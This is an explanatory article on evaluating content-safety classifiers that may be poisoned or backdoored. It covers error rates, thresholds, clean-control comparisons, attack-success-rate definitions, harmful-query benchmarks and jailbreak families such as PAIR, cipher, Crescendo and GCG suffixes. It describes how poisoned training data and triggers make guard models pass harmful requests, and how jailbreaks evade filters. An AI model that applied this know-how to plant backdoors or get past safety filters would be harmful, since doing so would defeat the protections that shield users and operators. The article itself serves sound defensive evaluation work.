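# Measuring poisoned and backdoored content-safety classifiers with harmful-query benchmarks

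## Safety classifiers, poisoning and the error rates that reveal it

A content-safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chat models use these classifiers as filters, which can stop a request for weapons instructions even when the chat model would have answered it. Many current classifiers, called guard models, are themselves language models adapted to output a verdict instead of a conversation. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and anyone who can tamper with those examples may be able to teach it to let harmful requests through. Researchers measure that damage by running the classifier on a harmful-query benchmark, a fixed, published set of requests that its creators judge harmful, and counting how many it labels safe. This count is easy to produce, but it is harder to work out how many of the errors come from the tampering, because an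 untampered classifier also labels some harmful requests safe.

A safety classifier can check the user's prompt before it reaches the chat model or check the model's answer afterwards. Anthropic runs automated checks on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and a less capable model may answer flagged requests. According to the article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, these classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. A list of harmful queries is enough to test a classifier that checks prompts, but testing one that checks answers requires harmful answers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, scores prompt and answer classification separately.

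### From a score to a label

Some guard models return more than a verdict. The model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also returns the policy category that the text falls under and a confidence for that category, so an application can block a high-confidence request and send a doubtful one to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Benchmarks mostly use only the verdict.

Behind the verdict there is usually a number. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a filtering platform for language models, has a typical recipe. The first word of the guard model's output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the model gives each of the two words a raw score. Call the scores s and u. Then

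p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

and the label is "unsafe" if this probability is at least as high as a chosen threshold, and "safe" otherwise. If u exceeds s by 2, the probability is about 0.88. The text is then unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and safe at a threshold of 0.9, though neither the text nor the model has changed.

Two error rates describe the result. With "harmful" as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the classifier labels unsafe and a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it labels safe. A false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it labels unsafe, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it labels safe. The false-negative rate and the false-positive rate are

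FNR = FN / (FN + TP)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The FNR is calculated only from harmful items and the FPR only from harmless items, so a benchmark made up entirely of harmful queries cannot measure the FPR.

The following invented figures show one classifier, on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | FN | TP | FNR | FP | TN | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 194 | 3% | 120 | 880 | 12% |
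| 0.5 | 30 | 170 | 15% | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 110 | 45% | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |

The FNR rises from 3% in the first row to 45% in the last, even though the training data is the same. An FNR is close to uninterpretable unless it is reported with both its threshold and the FPR at that threshold.

The conventional threshold is 0.5, but it isn't necessarily the best one. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* varied the threshold, two fine-tuned guard models (ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B) reached their best balance of precision and recall at about 0.1. Operators tend to prefer higher thresholds because false positives annoy customers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that production guards run at a low FPR for this reason, and that some perform poorly at that setting. The reasoning-based guard it examined, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, put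 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (1 − FNR).

One sensible way to set a threshold is to score a batch of known harmless items and choose the value that only a small share q of them exceed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a guarantee for this procedure. With m harmless items, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is no higher than

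q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

With 1,000 items, a target of 1% and δ = 0.05, that bound is about 5.3%. The guarantee limits false positives but not the FNR, so a classifier poisoned to allow every harmful request could easily pass this check.

### Poisoning, and three ways a classifier can go wrong

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, broadly defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage of a machine-learning system. The relevant kind here is tampering with the training data so that the trained model errs as the attacker wants. NIST considers such attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists cases, including two that involve filters. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal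 until it misclassified the family. Both systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, and some safety classifiers do too. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran laboratory attacks on a pipeline that retrains a classifier on newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

The poisoning rate is the usual measure of how much tampering took place. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) writes it as M/N, where M is the number of poisoned examples and N is the total number of examples. Two papers that quote the same percentage may be using different denominators. Huang and colleagues divide by their whole training set of 6,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, so their 1% is at most 60 examples. All the tampering was in the harmful half, and 60 examples would be 2% of that half.

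What the tampering does to the classifier can take quite different forms, and the difference decides whether an ordinary test will pick it up.

A general loss of accuracy is the crudest effect of poisoning and the easiest to notice. NIST calls attacks that cause it availability poisoning and observes that standard metrics usually expose them because the drop is so large. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a classifier trained at a 5% poisoning rate flagged between 39% and 50% of ordinary harmless queries, depending on the dataset, while a classifier trained on clean data flagged between 0.8% and 3.2%. Almost any sample of everyday traffic would reveal an increase that large.

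Errors confined to one topic are harder to see in pooled figures. When Huang and colleagues targeted single academic subjects at a 1% poisoning rate, the classifier flagged on average 77.8% of harmless questions in the targeted subject and 4.7% in the others. Poisoning can also concentrate misses in one topic. Suppose that 20 of the 200 harmful prompts in the middle row of the table above concern one topic, and that the classifier missed 3 of them before poisoning. If it now misses all 20, the overall FNR rises from 15% to 23.5%, while overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.6%. A tester who looks only at accuracy would probably attribute that drop to noise, whereas a breakdown by topic would show an FNR of 100% for the targeted topic.

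A backdoored classifier makes its planted error only when the input contains a certain signal, the trigger. The trigger may be a word or phrase, but it can also be a theme or a style of writing, so it can resemble a topic. They differ in practice because a topic belongs to the request itself, whereas an attacker can add a trigger to any request. Without the trigger, the classifier may behave exactly as before. When Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) backdoored a small guard model in *BADJUDGE*, its accuracy on untouched inputs went from 92.72% to 92.74%. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) makes the same distinction for chat models: widely used safety benchmarks may expose general poisoning, but a backdoored model misbehaves only when it gets its trigger.

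In nearly all studies in this field, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and know the trigger, so they measure only how strong a known backdoor is. A good score on a standard benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger is no evidence that a classifier is free of backdoors.

A high false positive rate (FPR) can also lead to more false negatives. Huang and colleagues note that a classifier with a high FPR is unusable, so its operator may have to move the threshold and accept a lower detection rate. An attack that at first causes only false positives can therefore let jailbreaks through.

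### The four-cell comparison

Suppose a poisoned classifier labels 92% of harmful items safe when they carry the trigger. That figure could reflect an effective backdoor, a trigger that confuses any classifier, or a model that misses most harmful items even without the trigger. To tell these apart, researchers train a second model, the clean control, in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Both models then label the same harmful items twice, once without the trigger and once with it. The false negative rates (FNRs) below are invented.

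| | Harmful items without the trigger | The same items with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 12% | 20% |
| Poisoned classifier | 14% | 92% |

The clean control's FNR without the trigger is the ordinary miss rate, which depends on the base model, the training data and the threshold. Adding the trigger raises it by 8 points, and because the control isn't poisoned, this increase comes from the altered text. The poisoned classifier's FNR without the trigger shows whether the tampering did general damage; here it added only 2 points. The poisoned classifier's FNR with the trigger is the headline figure, which combines all of these effects with the backdoor's.

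The poisoning effect is the difference between the two models on triggered items:

poisoning effect = triggered FNR of the poisoned classifier − triggered FNR of the clean control

Here the difference is 92 − 20 = 72 percentage points. Many papers lead readers to subtract the poisoned classifier's untriggered FNR instead, which gives 78 points but includes misses that the trigger text would have caused even without the backdoor.

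Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed essentially this measure for text classifiers in general. They trained clean and poisoned versions of several classifiers and tested both on items containing the trigger. On a dataset of offensive language, with sentence structure as the trigger, a clean model assigned the attacker's label to 3.76% of the items and the poisoned model to 99.19%, which shows a real backdoor. On a hate-speech dataset, with a poetic style as the trigger, the figures for the same architecture were 88.55% and 90.04%. A paper that reported only the poisoned model's figure would report a 90% success rate, even though poisoning added only about 1.5 percentage points.

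They traced the clean models' errors to two sources. Rewriting a sentence in another style can produce text unlike anything in the training data, as happened with about a fifth of the triggered items in one of their test sets. It can also change the sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. A harmful query, for example, may be so heavily disguised that it no longer asks for anything harmful, and the classifier is then right to pass it. Their measure takes the absolute value of the difference, so a poisoned classifier that does better than its control can look like a successful attack. The signed difference is preferable here because it avoids this problem.

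The guard model of Tong and colleagues is a milder example. Its attack success rate was 45.03% before poisoning and 82.87% after, so it rose by 37.84 points, less than half of the final rate.

The poisoning effect has a limitation too, because it doesn't distinguish a backdoor from general damage to the classifier. For example, a poisoned classifier might miss 70% of harmful items without the trigger and 76% with it, while the clean control misses 12% and 20%. The poisoning effect is then 56 points, even though there is no backdoor. Only the untriggered error rates show this, because the poisoned classifier is already 58 points worse than the control without the trigger. The formula therefore measures the total harm that poisoning does on triggered items, and that harm counts as a backdoor only if the poisoned classifier behaves more or less normally when the trigger is absent.

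The word "clean" has different meanings in the two papers' tables. In Shen and colleagues' tables, it refers to the unpoisoned model's results on items with the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, also includes a matched unpoisoned control for every configuration, but in its main results table "clean" refers to the poisoned model's results on items without the trigger.

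All four cells contain only harmful items, but the test also needs harmless ones because some backdoors make a classifier flag too much. Huang and colleagues poisoned a classifier so that it flagged well over 90% of harmless queries that mentioned one chosen product. Such a classifier would look excellent on harmful items that name the product, because flagging everything keeps the FNR near zero. Harmless items containing the trigger would reveal the problem. They also help explain a high FNR on triggered harmful items. If the poisoned classifier passes both harmful and harmless items when the trigger is present, the trigger is pushing everything towards "safe", as that kind of backdoor is meant to. If it passes the harmful items and flags the harmless ones, the trigger has scrambled or reversed the labels. Finally, harmless items show whether the clean control and the poisoned classifier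 are running at comparable FPRs. Without that check, some of the gap in FNR could be due to the threshold effect from the first table.

### Two meanings of attack success rate

Most papers in this area report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, which for a classifier is a wrong label. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, defines ASR as the share of triggered test items that receive the attacker's label, counting only items whose true label is different. If the attacker's label is "safe", this is the triggered FNR. *LoRA as Oracle* words its definition more loosely, as the fraction of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Omitting the restriction on true labels can change the result a great deal. For example, if a classifier receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, all with the trigger, and labels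 20 of the harmful ones and 98 of the harmless ones "safe", the ASR is 20% by the strict definition. By the loose definition it is 59% (118 of 200), although 98 of those 118 "successes" are correct labels.

An attack on a chat model aims to produce a harmful answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the number of malicious results divided by the number of requests that contain the trigger. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses another language model with written rules to decide which results are malicious. An answer that stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable specifics counts as a refusal, and a story that includes them counts as compliance. These rules are reasonable, but different ones would give a different ASR for the same answers. A classifier's one-word label doesn't require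 this kind of interpretation, although someone still had to decide that the query was harmful.

Hughes and colleagues use both meanings of success in one paper. For some models, success is a harmful answer, as scored by a judge model. For others, which they trained to act as safety classifiers, success is the word "safe" in reply to a harmful prompt, which they check with a simple text match. The two rates can differ widely in either direction. With Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, their strongest backdoor reached 100% on the classification task and 38% on the harmful-answer task. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 15% and 82%.

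When a classifier screens prompts for a chat model, a harmful answer gets through only if both fail. If the classifier passes 90% of triggered harmful prompts and the chat model answers 30% of those, the whole system's attack success rate (ASR) is 27%. A low ASR can therefore hide a broken classifier. If the classifier passes everything but the chat model refuses 97% of the time, the system's ASR is 3%. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which tests filters for the stored memory of AI agents, criticizes ASR for mixing detection with the robustness of the model behind the detector, and for not measuring how the filter handles harmless traffic. It instead scores the filter alone and recommends publishing the counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

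## Harmful-query benchmarks and their jailbreak variants

A false-negative rate depends on the harmful items in the test as well as on the classifier. Most researchers in this field take those items from a few public sets instead of writing their own. Nearly all of these sets date from 2023 and 2024, and most were built to test whether a chat model would answer a harmful request. They can also be used to test classifiers, but their original purpose affects what they contain and what it means when a classifier misses an item.

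### Sets built to test chat models

Zou and colleagues made AdvBench for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), where they looked for text strings that would make a chat model comply with many harmful requests at once. They wrote 50 harmful instructions and 100 harmful sentences by hand. An "uncensored" language model then generated more of each, ten at a time, from five examples. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), the first release had 500 instructions and 500 sentences, and later updates raised these to 520 and 574. Only the instructions are queries, which is why most papers report 520 items. All the items count as harmful by design, since the model was told to produce only harmful text.

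Machine generation produced a lot of repetition. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520. A classifier that recognises one of them will probably recognise the others, so together these 24 items can move the FNR by up to 4.6 percentage points. The set therefore provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

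MaliciousInstruct is smaller, with 100 questions in ten categories. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) lists the categories, which include tax fraud, defamation and hacking. A language model wrote these questions too. Souly and colleagues point to one about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses. A classifier that labels this question safe is arguably right, but the benchmark counts it as a miss, and in a set of 100 each such miss adds one percentage point to the FNR.

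*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 handwritten requests that would violate laws or widely held norms. The team wrote them using a GPT-4 summary of four AI companies' usage policies as a guide. Of these requests, 110 come with an image. The other 400 are text only and comprise 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 "contextual" requests that refer to an accompanying passage. The team also removed or reworded requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. This helps anyone measuring an FNR, because a classifier that passes an ambiguous request hasn't clearly made a mistake. Copyright may fall outside a classifier's policy, though, and a contextual request can lose its harmful meaning if the tester leaves out the passage.

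Mazeika and colleagues also wanted requests that a search engine couldn't satisfy. One of them searched Google for answers to 20 random items from each of three sets, and found them for 55% of the items from MaliciousInstruct, 50% from AdvBench and none from HarmBench's contextual set. The check was small, but it suggests that a classifier's misses are more serious on some sets than on others.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) assembled 100 harmful requests for *JailbreakBench*, in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55 themselves, took 18 from AdvBench, and drew the other 27 from HarmBench and an earlier red-teaming competition. Unusually, they also wrote a harmless request on the same topic for each harmful one, though they concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline.

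Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to correct faults they had found in older sets. It has 313 requests in six categories, and about 70% of the requests are new and about 10% come from AdvBench. They kept a request only if the latest models from the major providers refused it and a moderately capable model could answer it. Both rules make sense for testing chat models. When the set is used to test a classifier, the first rule favours requests that safety-trained models already refuse, which may be easier than average for a guard model with similar training. The second rule is irrelevant to a classifier, since a harmful request is harmful whether or not a model can fulfil it.

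*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides data for training safer chat models and for moderating their answers. Its provocative questions come mostly from an earlier red-teaming dataset. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, answered each question several times, and crowdworkers judged every question together with its answer. The dataset contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs built on 16,851 questions. The reported total of 333,963 pairs includes repeated judgments of the same pair.

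BeaverTails labels each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A pair with a harmful question is labeled safe if the answer is harmless. Each question has about six answers, so the same question can appear in both safe and unsafe pairs. These labels suit a classifier that reads the answer, but testing a prompt classifier on the questions alone requires new labels. Crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe only 81.68% of the time, so even a very good classifier would disagree with many individual judgments.

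Newer sets cover more ground than these, but researchers still use them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised benchmark for the field. In July 2026 Hughes and colleagues tested backdoored chat models on 100 prompts from each of the six sets. They treated StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench as held-out data, since their models had not trained on those three. However, JailbreakBench took up to 45 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and the competition, and about 30 of StrongREJECT's requests also come from AdvBench. Because of this overlap, similar results on all six sets are weaker confirmation than similar results on six independent sets would be.

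### Sets built for classifiers

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) made WildGuardTest specifically to test moderation tools. It starts from 1,725 machine-generated pairs of prompts and answers, with harmful and harmless prompts in both direct and jailbreak styles. To make the jailbreak-style prompts, they extracted tactics from real conversations and applied several at a time to plain requests.

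The harmless jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuardTest help identify classifiers that have learned to flag elaborate role-play rather than harm. Such a classifier would have a low FNR on harmful jailbreaks, so it would look accurate on an all-harmful set. On WildGuardTest, it would also flag the harmless role-play, which would raise its FPR.

Three annotators labelled each item, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rao and colleagues call such values moderate to substantial. They dropped items on which no two annotators agreed and inspected by hand those where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label. Most of the older sets were checked less, and the modest kappa suggests that it is inherently hard to judge whether a prompt is harmful.

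*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 user inputs sampled from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chat model, over two weeks in the spring of 2023. Of these, 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. These low rates are realistic, but they leave only about 720 toxic inputs and 180 jailbreaks in the whole set, and about 360 and 90 in the test half.

Four researchers labelled the inputs, with some help from software. In the first round, they accepted 4,668 of 7,599 inputs as non-toxic because Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave those inputs very low scores. This saved about 60% of the work, and a trial suggested that the filter would miss about 1 toxic input in 48. The researchers then evaluated classifiers only on the inputs that humans had labelled. This excluded many of the easiest harmless inputs, so a classifier's FPR is probably higher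 on the remainder than on all the traffic.

### Harmless items for the false-positive rate

An FPR measured on deliberately difficult prompts isn't interchangeable with one measured on everyday prompts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest* to expose chat models that refuse too much. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. A classifier's FPR on XSTest mainly measures how often alarming words mislead it, and its FPR on ordinary traffic is likely to be much lower.

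Many researchers take everyday queries from *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for it by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their chats. The collection contains many toxic conversations, so a random sample isn't a harmless set. Suppose that 3% of the queries in a sample are harmful, and that a classifier flags 90% of the harmful queries and 1% of the others. A tester who treats the whole sample as harmless would report an FPR of 3.7%, although the true figure is 1%.

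The usual remedy is to filter the sample first. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat queries that had passed OpenAI's moderation tool and a second toxicity detector. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) instead used the dataset's own tags to exclude adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable conversations. Automatic filters create a milder version of the ToxicChat problem in reverse, because they remove harmless queries that they wrongly flag. These queries are also the most likely to cause false positives in the classifier being tested, so the measured FPR comes out too low.

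WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, has huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of its collection period. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. A sample from the later months might not represent ordinary users well.

| Set | Size | Origin of the items | Original purpose | Rates for a classifier |
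|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 instructions | Language model, from hand-written examples | Attacks on chat models | FNR |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 questions | Language model | Attacks on chat models | FNR |
| HarmBench | 400 text requests, 110 with images | Researchers, guided by company policies | Attacks on and defences of chat models | FNR |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests | Mostly new, partly from older sets | Attacks on chat models | FNR |
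| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | 55 of the harmful ones new, the rest from older sets | Attacks on and defences of chat models | FNR, and FPR on difficult items |
| BeaverTails | 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs | Red-team questions, answers from Alpaca-7B | Safety training and answer moderation | FNR and FPR, for answers |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 pairs before final checks | Language models | Testing classifiers | FNR and FPR |
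| ToxicChat | 10,166 inputs | Users of a public chatbot | Testing classifiers | FNR and FPR |
| XSTest | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | Researchers | Finding excessive refusals | Mainly FPR on difficult items |
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations | ChatGPT users | Studying how people use chatbots | FPR, after filtering |

### Using a chat-model benchmark on a classifier

These benchmarks use different definitions of a successful attack on a chat model. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's attempt to comply as a success even if the answer is wrong, to separate the model's willingness from its ability. Souly and colleagues instead score how specific and convincing the answer is. The difference doesn't affect tests of a prompt classifier, which produces no answer to judge.

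The first four sets in the table contain only harmful items, so measuring an FPR requires harmless items from elsewhere, which can let a classifier separate the two groups by style without recognising harm. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from five sources. Two of the sources supply a total of 700 jailbreak prompts and no harmless ones, while another supplies 500 ordinary conversation prompts, so a classifier could tell these apart by style alone. The 200 JailbreakBench prompts are a better check because their harmful and harmless halves cover the same topics. The exact mixture is hard to reconstruct because Young reports a total of 510 harmless prompts, but the figures for the individual sources add up to 610.

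Most of the older requests are blunt as well. *Behind the Mask* (2025), a benchmark of disguised requests, reports that AdvBench's prompts are generally direct about their harmful intent and that JailbreakBench's often ask for harmful content outright. A low FNR on such requests is a minimum requirement for a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles requests that hide their purpose.

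A benchmark's size limits how precisely it can measure a classifier's false-negative rate (FNR). If a classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful items, the 95% confidence interval for its FNR is about 5.5% to 17.4%. At the same rate, 52 misses in 520 items, the interval narrows to 7.7% to 12.9%, though it is somewhat wider for AdvBench because some of its items repeat. Even 100 items are enough to reveal a backdoor that adds 70 points to the FNR, but general damage of 3 or 4 points is easy to miss with either size.

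### Four families of jailbreak

Researchers make the test harder by turning the plain requests into jailbreak variants. Dozens of methods exist, and most of those that matter for classifier tests fall into four families.

PAIR uses one language model to reword a harmful request repeatedly, based on the target model's responses, until the target gives a harmful answer. The resulting prompt usually reads as ordinary prose, often with a story or a professional reason around the request, and a classifier has to detect the request within that text.

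Cipher attacks encode the request, which hides the harmful words. A classifier may miss an encoded request only because it can't read the code, or flag one only because it flags any encoded text. Testing for the second problem requires harmless requests encoded the same way, which an all-harmful benchmark doesn't provide.

In a Crescendo attack, a language model leads the conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns. The tester has to decide whether to give the classifier only the last message or the whole conversation. These are different tests, because the last message may look innocent on its own. ToxicChat isn't suitable for testing multi-turn attacks like this, since Lin and colleagues kept only the first exchange of each conversation.

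GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of text that often looks like nonsense. An algorithm uses gradients from an open model to search for the suffix that makes a compliant reply most likely. Mazeika and colleagues report that this takes 20 minutes for a single case on a 7-billion-parameter model with one data-centre GPU, so there is a clear incentive to reuse existing suffixes. JailbreakBench publishes a collection of jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR and other methods.

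Two papers that each report a result for the jailbreak family "Cipher" may have used quite different texts, and at least one of the classifiers may have trained on something similar. Peng and colleagues ran six methods, including PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo, on AdvBench requests and made two versions of each. Their second version of Cipher uses a different code from the first, and their second version of Crescendo encodes the user's messages, so it mixes two families. They then retrained a guard model on jailbreaks modelled on a single example of each method. Huang and colleagues later poisoned this kind of pipeline. After retraining, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% for the familiar versions and 93.6% for the unfamiliar ones.

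### Variants made for a different target

PAIR stops when the chat model answers the harmful request, and GCG optimises its suffix against a chat model. Neither is normally designed to evade a separate safety classifier. Running a classifier on the finished variants therefore measures how well an attack on one system transfers to another, and such transfer is unreliable. Even among chat models, Mazeika and colleagues found that every attack they tried had a low success rate on at least one model.

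Chao and colleagues rightly conclude that, for defences in general, attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. If a classifier misses 15% of stored jailbreaks, an attacker who can query that classifier and adapt may succeed much more often. The 15% figure still estimates the risk from real but less capable attackers who copy jailbreaks off the internet.

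Stored variants may be easier for a classifier than the plain requests, because the classifier can detect the disguise itself. A small classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat caught 68.7% of toxic inputs overall and 83.5% of jailbreaks. Other classifiers in their tests did worse on jailbreaks, so whether jailbreak variants are harder depends on the training data. A rise in the FNR is therefore not necessarily evidence of tampering.

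Jailbreak variants aimed at a third system are useful for comparing a poisoned classifier with its clean control because they put neither classifier at a disadvantage. If the researcher instead optimises variants against the poisoned classifier and then tests the control on the same ones, part of the gap between their results would come from the optimisation. Optimising against the control might produce a gap in the other direction. A fair test of adaptive attacks has to attack each classifier separately with the same effort.

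### When the disguise removes the harm

Testers usually label a rewritten request as harmful because the original was harmful. But jailbreak methods, such as the stylistic triggers that Shen and colleagues studied, can remove the harm from a request. If the classifier then correctly labels the rewritten request as safe, the benchmark counts that as a miss.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Let d be the share of variants that are no longer harmful, c the share of those that the classifier passes, and f its true FNR on the variants that are still harmful. The measured rate is then

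measured FNR = d × c + (1 − d) × f

Suppose a quarter of the jailbreak variants are no longer harmful, and the classifier passes 90% of those. If its false-negative rate (FNR) on the variants that are still harmful is 10%, the measured FNR is 30%. Three-quarters of the reported misses, or 22.5 of the 30 percentage points, would be correct decisions.

In the four-cell comparison, the same labeling error can understate the effect of poisoning. Suppose the clean control and the poisoned classifier from the earlier invented example have true triggered FNRs of 20% and 92%. If a quarter of the triggered items are harmless and both models pass all of them, the measured rates are 40% and 94%. Both are too high, but the difference between them falls from 72 points to 54. This is one more reason to report the effect of poisoning separately from the attack success rate, which bad labels exaggerate.

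How much checking a test needs depends on how its prompts were altered. GCG and triggers that add a single word keep the original request in full. An exact code also keeps it, provided that somebody can decode it. PAIR and Crescendo can change the request, as can the paraphrase trigger of Hughes and colleagues, which rewrites the whole prompt in a particular style of speech. For these methods, a person should read at least a sample of the finished items without knowing the original label or the classifier's output. A language model can do some of this work. In an audit of 500 items, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on prompt harm 92% of the time, but the 8% disagreement is as large as some of the effects under study.

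Relabelling also can't settle whether a classifier should flag an encoded request that no available chat model can decode. The user's intention is harmful, but the prompt can't produce a harmful answer. Souly and colleagues found a related effect with successful jailbreaks, which tend to make the model's answers less capable. When they tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. A classifier that judges intention should flag such prompts, but one meant to prevent harmful answers has less reason to, so a benchmark has to specify which response counts as correct.

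### Keeping only the jailbreaks that worked

One possible solution is to run every variant on a chat model and keep those that produce a harmful answer, since a successful jailbreak presumably still contains a harmful request. Peng and colleagues start from successful attacks because a company would notice those and want to block them. They also leave out any method that never succeeds against a given chat model. This is sensible for their purpose, but the remaining variants are no longer a representative sample of jailbreak attempts.

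Which variants survive depends on the chat model. A weak model answers many clumsy variants that a strong one would refuse, and a small model may fail on encoded requests that a larger one can decode. Two testers who start with the same AdvBench items and methods can therefore end up with different sets, and their classifiers' FNRs won't be comparable.

Which jailbreak attempts count as successful depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 200 jailbreak exchanges and 100 harmless ones. The best judge, Llama-3-70B, wrongly called 11.6% of harmless answers harmful and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. A simple rule that looks for fixed phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% of harmless answers and missed 9.1% of harmful ones. If 20% of attempts really succeed and these error rates hold, about a third of the jailbreaks that Llama-3-70B labels successful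 would be failures, as would nearly three-quarters of those that the phrase rule labels successful. The labels of jailbreaks selected by a judge therefore still need to be checked.

The distortion is greatest if a guard model was already screening the prompts when the researchers collected the successes. If the guard passes 300 of 1,000 harmful variants and the chat model answers 100 of those, the guard's FNR is 30% on all the variants but 100% on the successes, because a variant could only succeed by getting past the guard. The successes would also be useless for measuring whether poisoning made the guard worse, since the original guard already misses all of them. A similar guard model's FNR would be inflated too, though by less.

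Repeated attempts raise another problem with the denominator. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of test cases that work, whereas PAIR keeps trying until one does. If a classifier has a per-variant FNR of 10% and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at each request, at least one variant gets through for about 88% of the requests. Readers can tell which rate a paper reports only if it states how many requests it began with, how many variants it made of each and how many it discarded at every step.

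## Toxicity filters: label-flip rates and the need for a baseline

Researchers were measuring backdoors in content filters before guard models existed. Around 2020, a typical filter was a small language model such as BERT, which a company would download pre-trained and fine-tune (train further) on its own labelled examples. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested whether a backdoor in the downloaded model would survive fine-tuning into a sentiment classifier, spam filter or toxicity filter. They fine-tuned the toxicity filters on OffensEval, a set of tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or not offensive.

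In this scenario, the company's own training set has a poisoning rate of zero, because all the tampering happened earlier, in the model it downloaded. Half of the examples at that earlier stage carried the trigger. Neither figure is comparable with the poisoning rate in a study where the filter's training set is poisoned directly.

### The label-flip rate

Kurita and colleagues took every toxic item in their evaluation data, added the trigger and counted how many the filter then labelled as harmless. They called the result the label-flip rate (LFR). *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) applies the same ratio to any target label, meaning the label that the attacker wants:

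LFR = (items with a different true label that receive the target label) / (all items with a different true label)

For a toxicity filter, the target label is "not toxic". The label-flip rate (LFR) is then the fraction of triggered toxic items that the filter labels "not toxic", or FN / (FN + TP). This equals the false-negative rate (FNR) on those items and the attack success rate (ASR) in its strict definition.

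The name is misleading, though. A label flips if the filter was right before the attack and wrong after it, but the formula doesn't include the filter's predictions from before the attack. Kurita and colleagues describe the LFR as the share of items misclassified "due to the attack", yet it also includes items that an untampered filter would miss. In their own results, the unpoisoned toxicity filter has an LFR of 7.3%.

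That baseline is small compared with the attack's effects. When the attacker had the company's own dataset, all three tested versions of the attack reached an LFR of at least 99.2%. When the attacker had only a different toxicity dataset, the simplest version reached 74.2% or 79.5%, depending on the dataset, and the strongest reached 96.7% or 100%. On tweets without the trigger, the poisoned filters scored between 77.3 and 81.2 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights both classes equally. The unpoisoned filter scored 80.2, and three of the nine poisoned filters scored higher.

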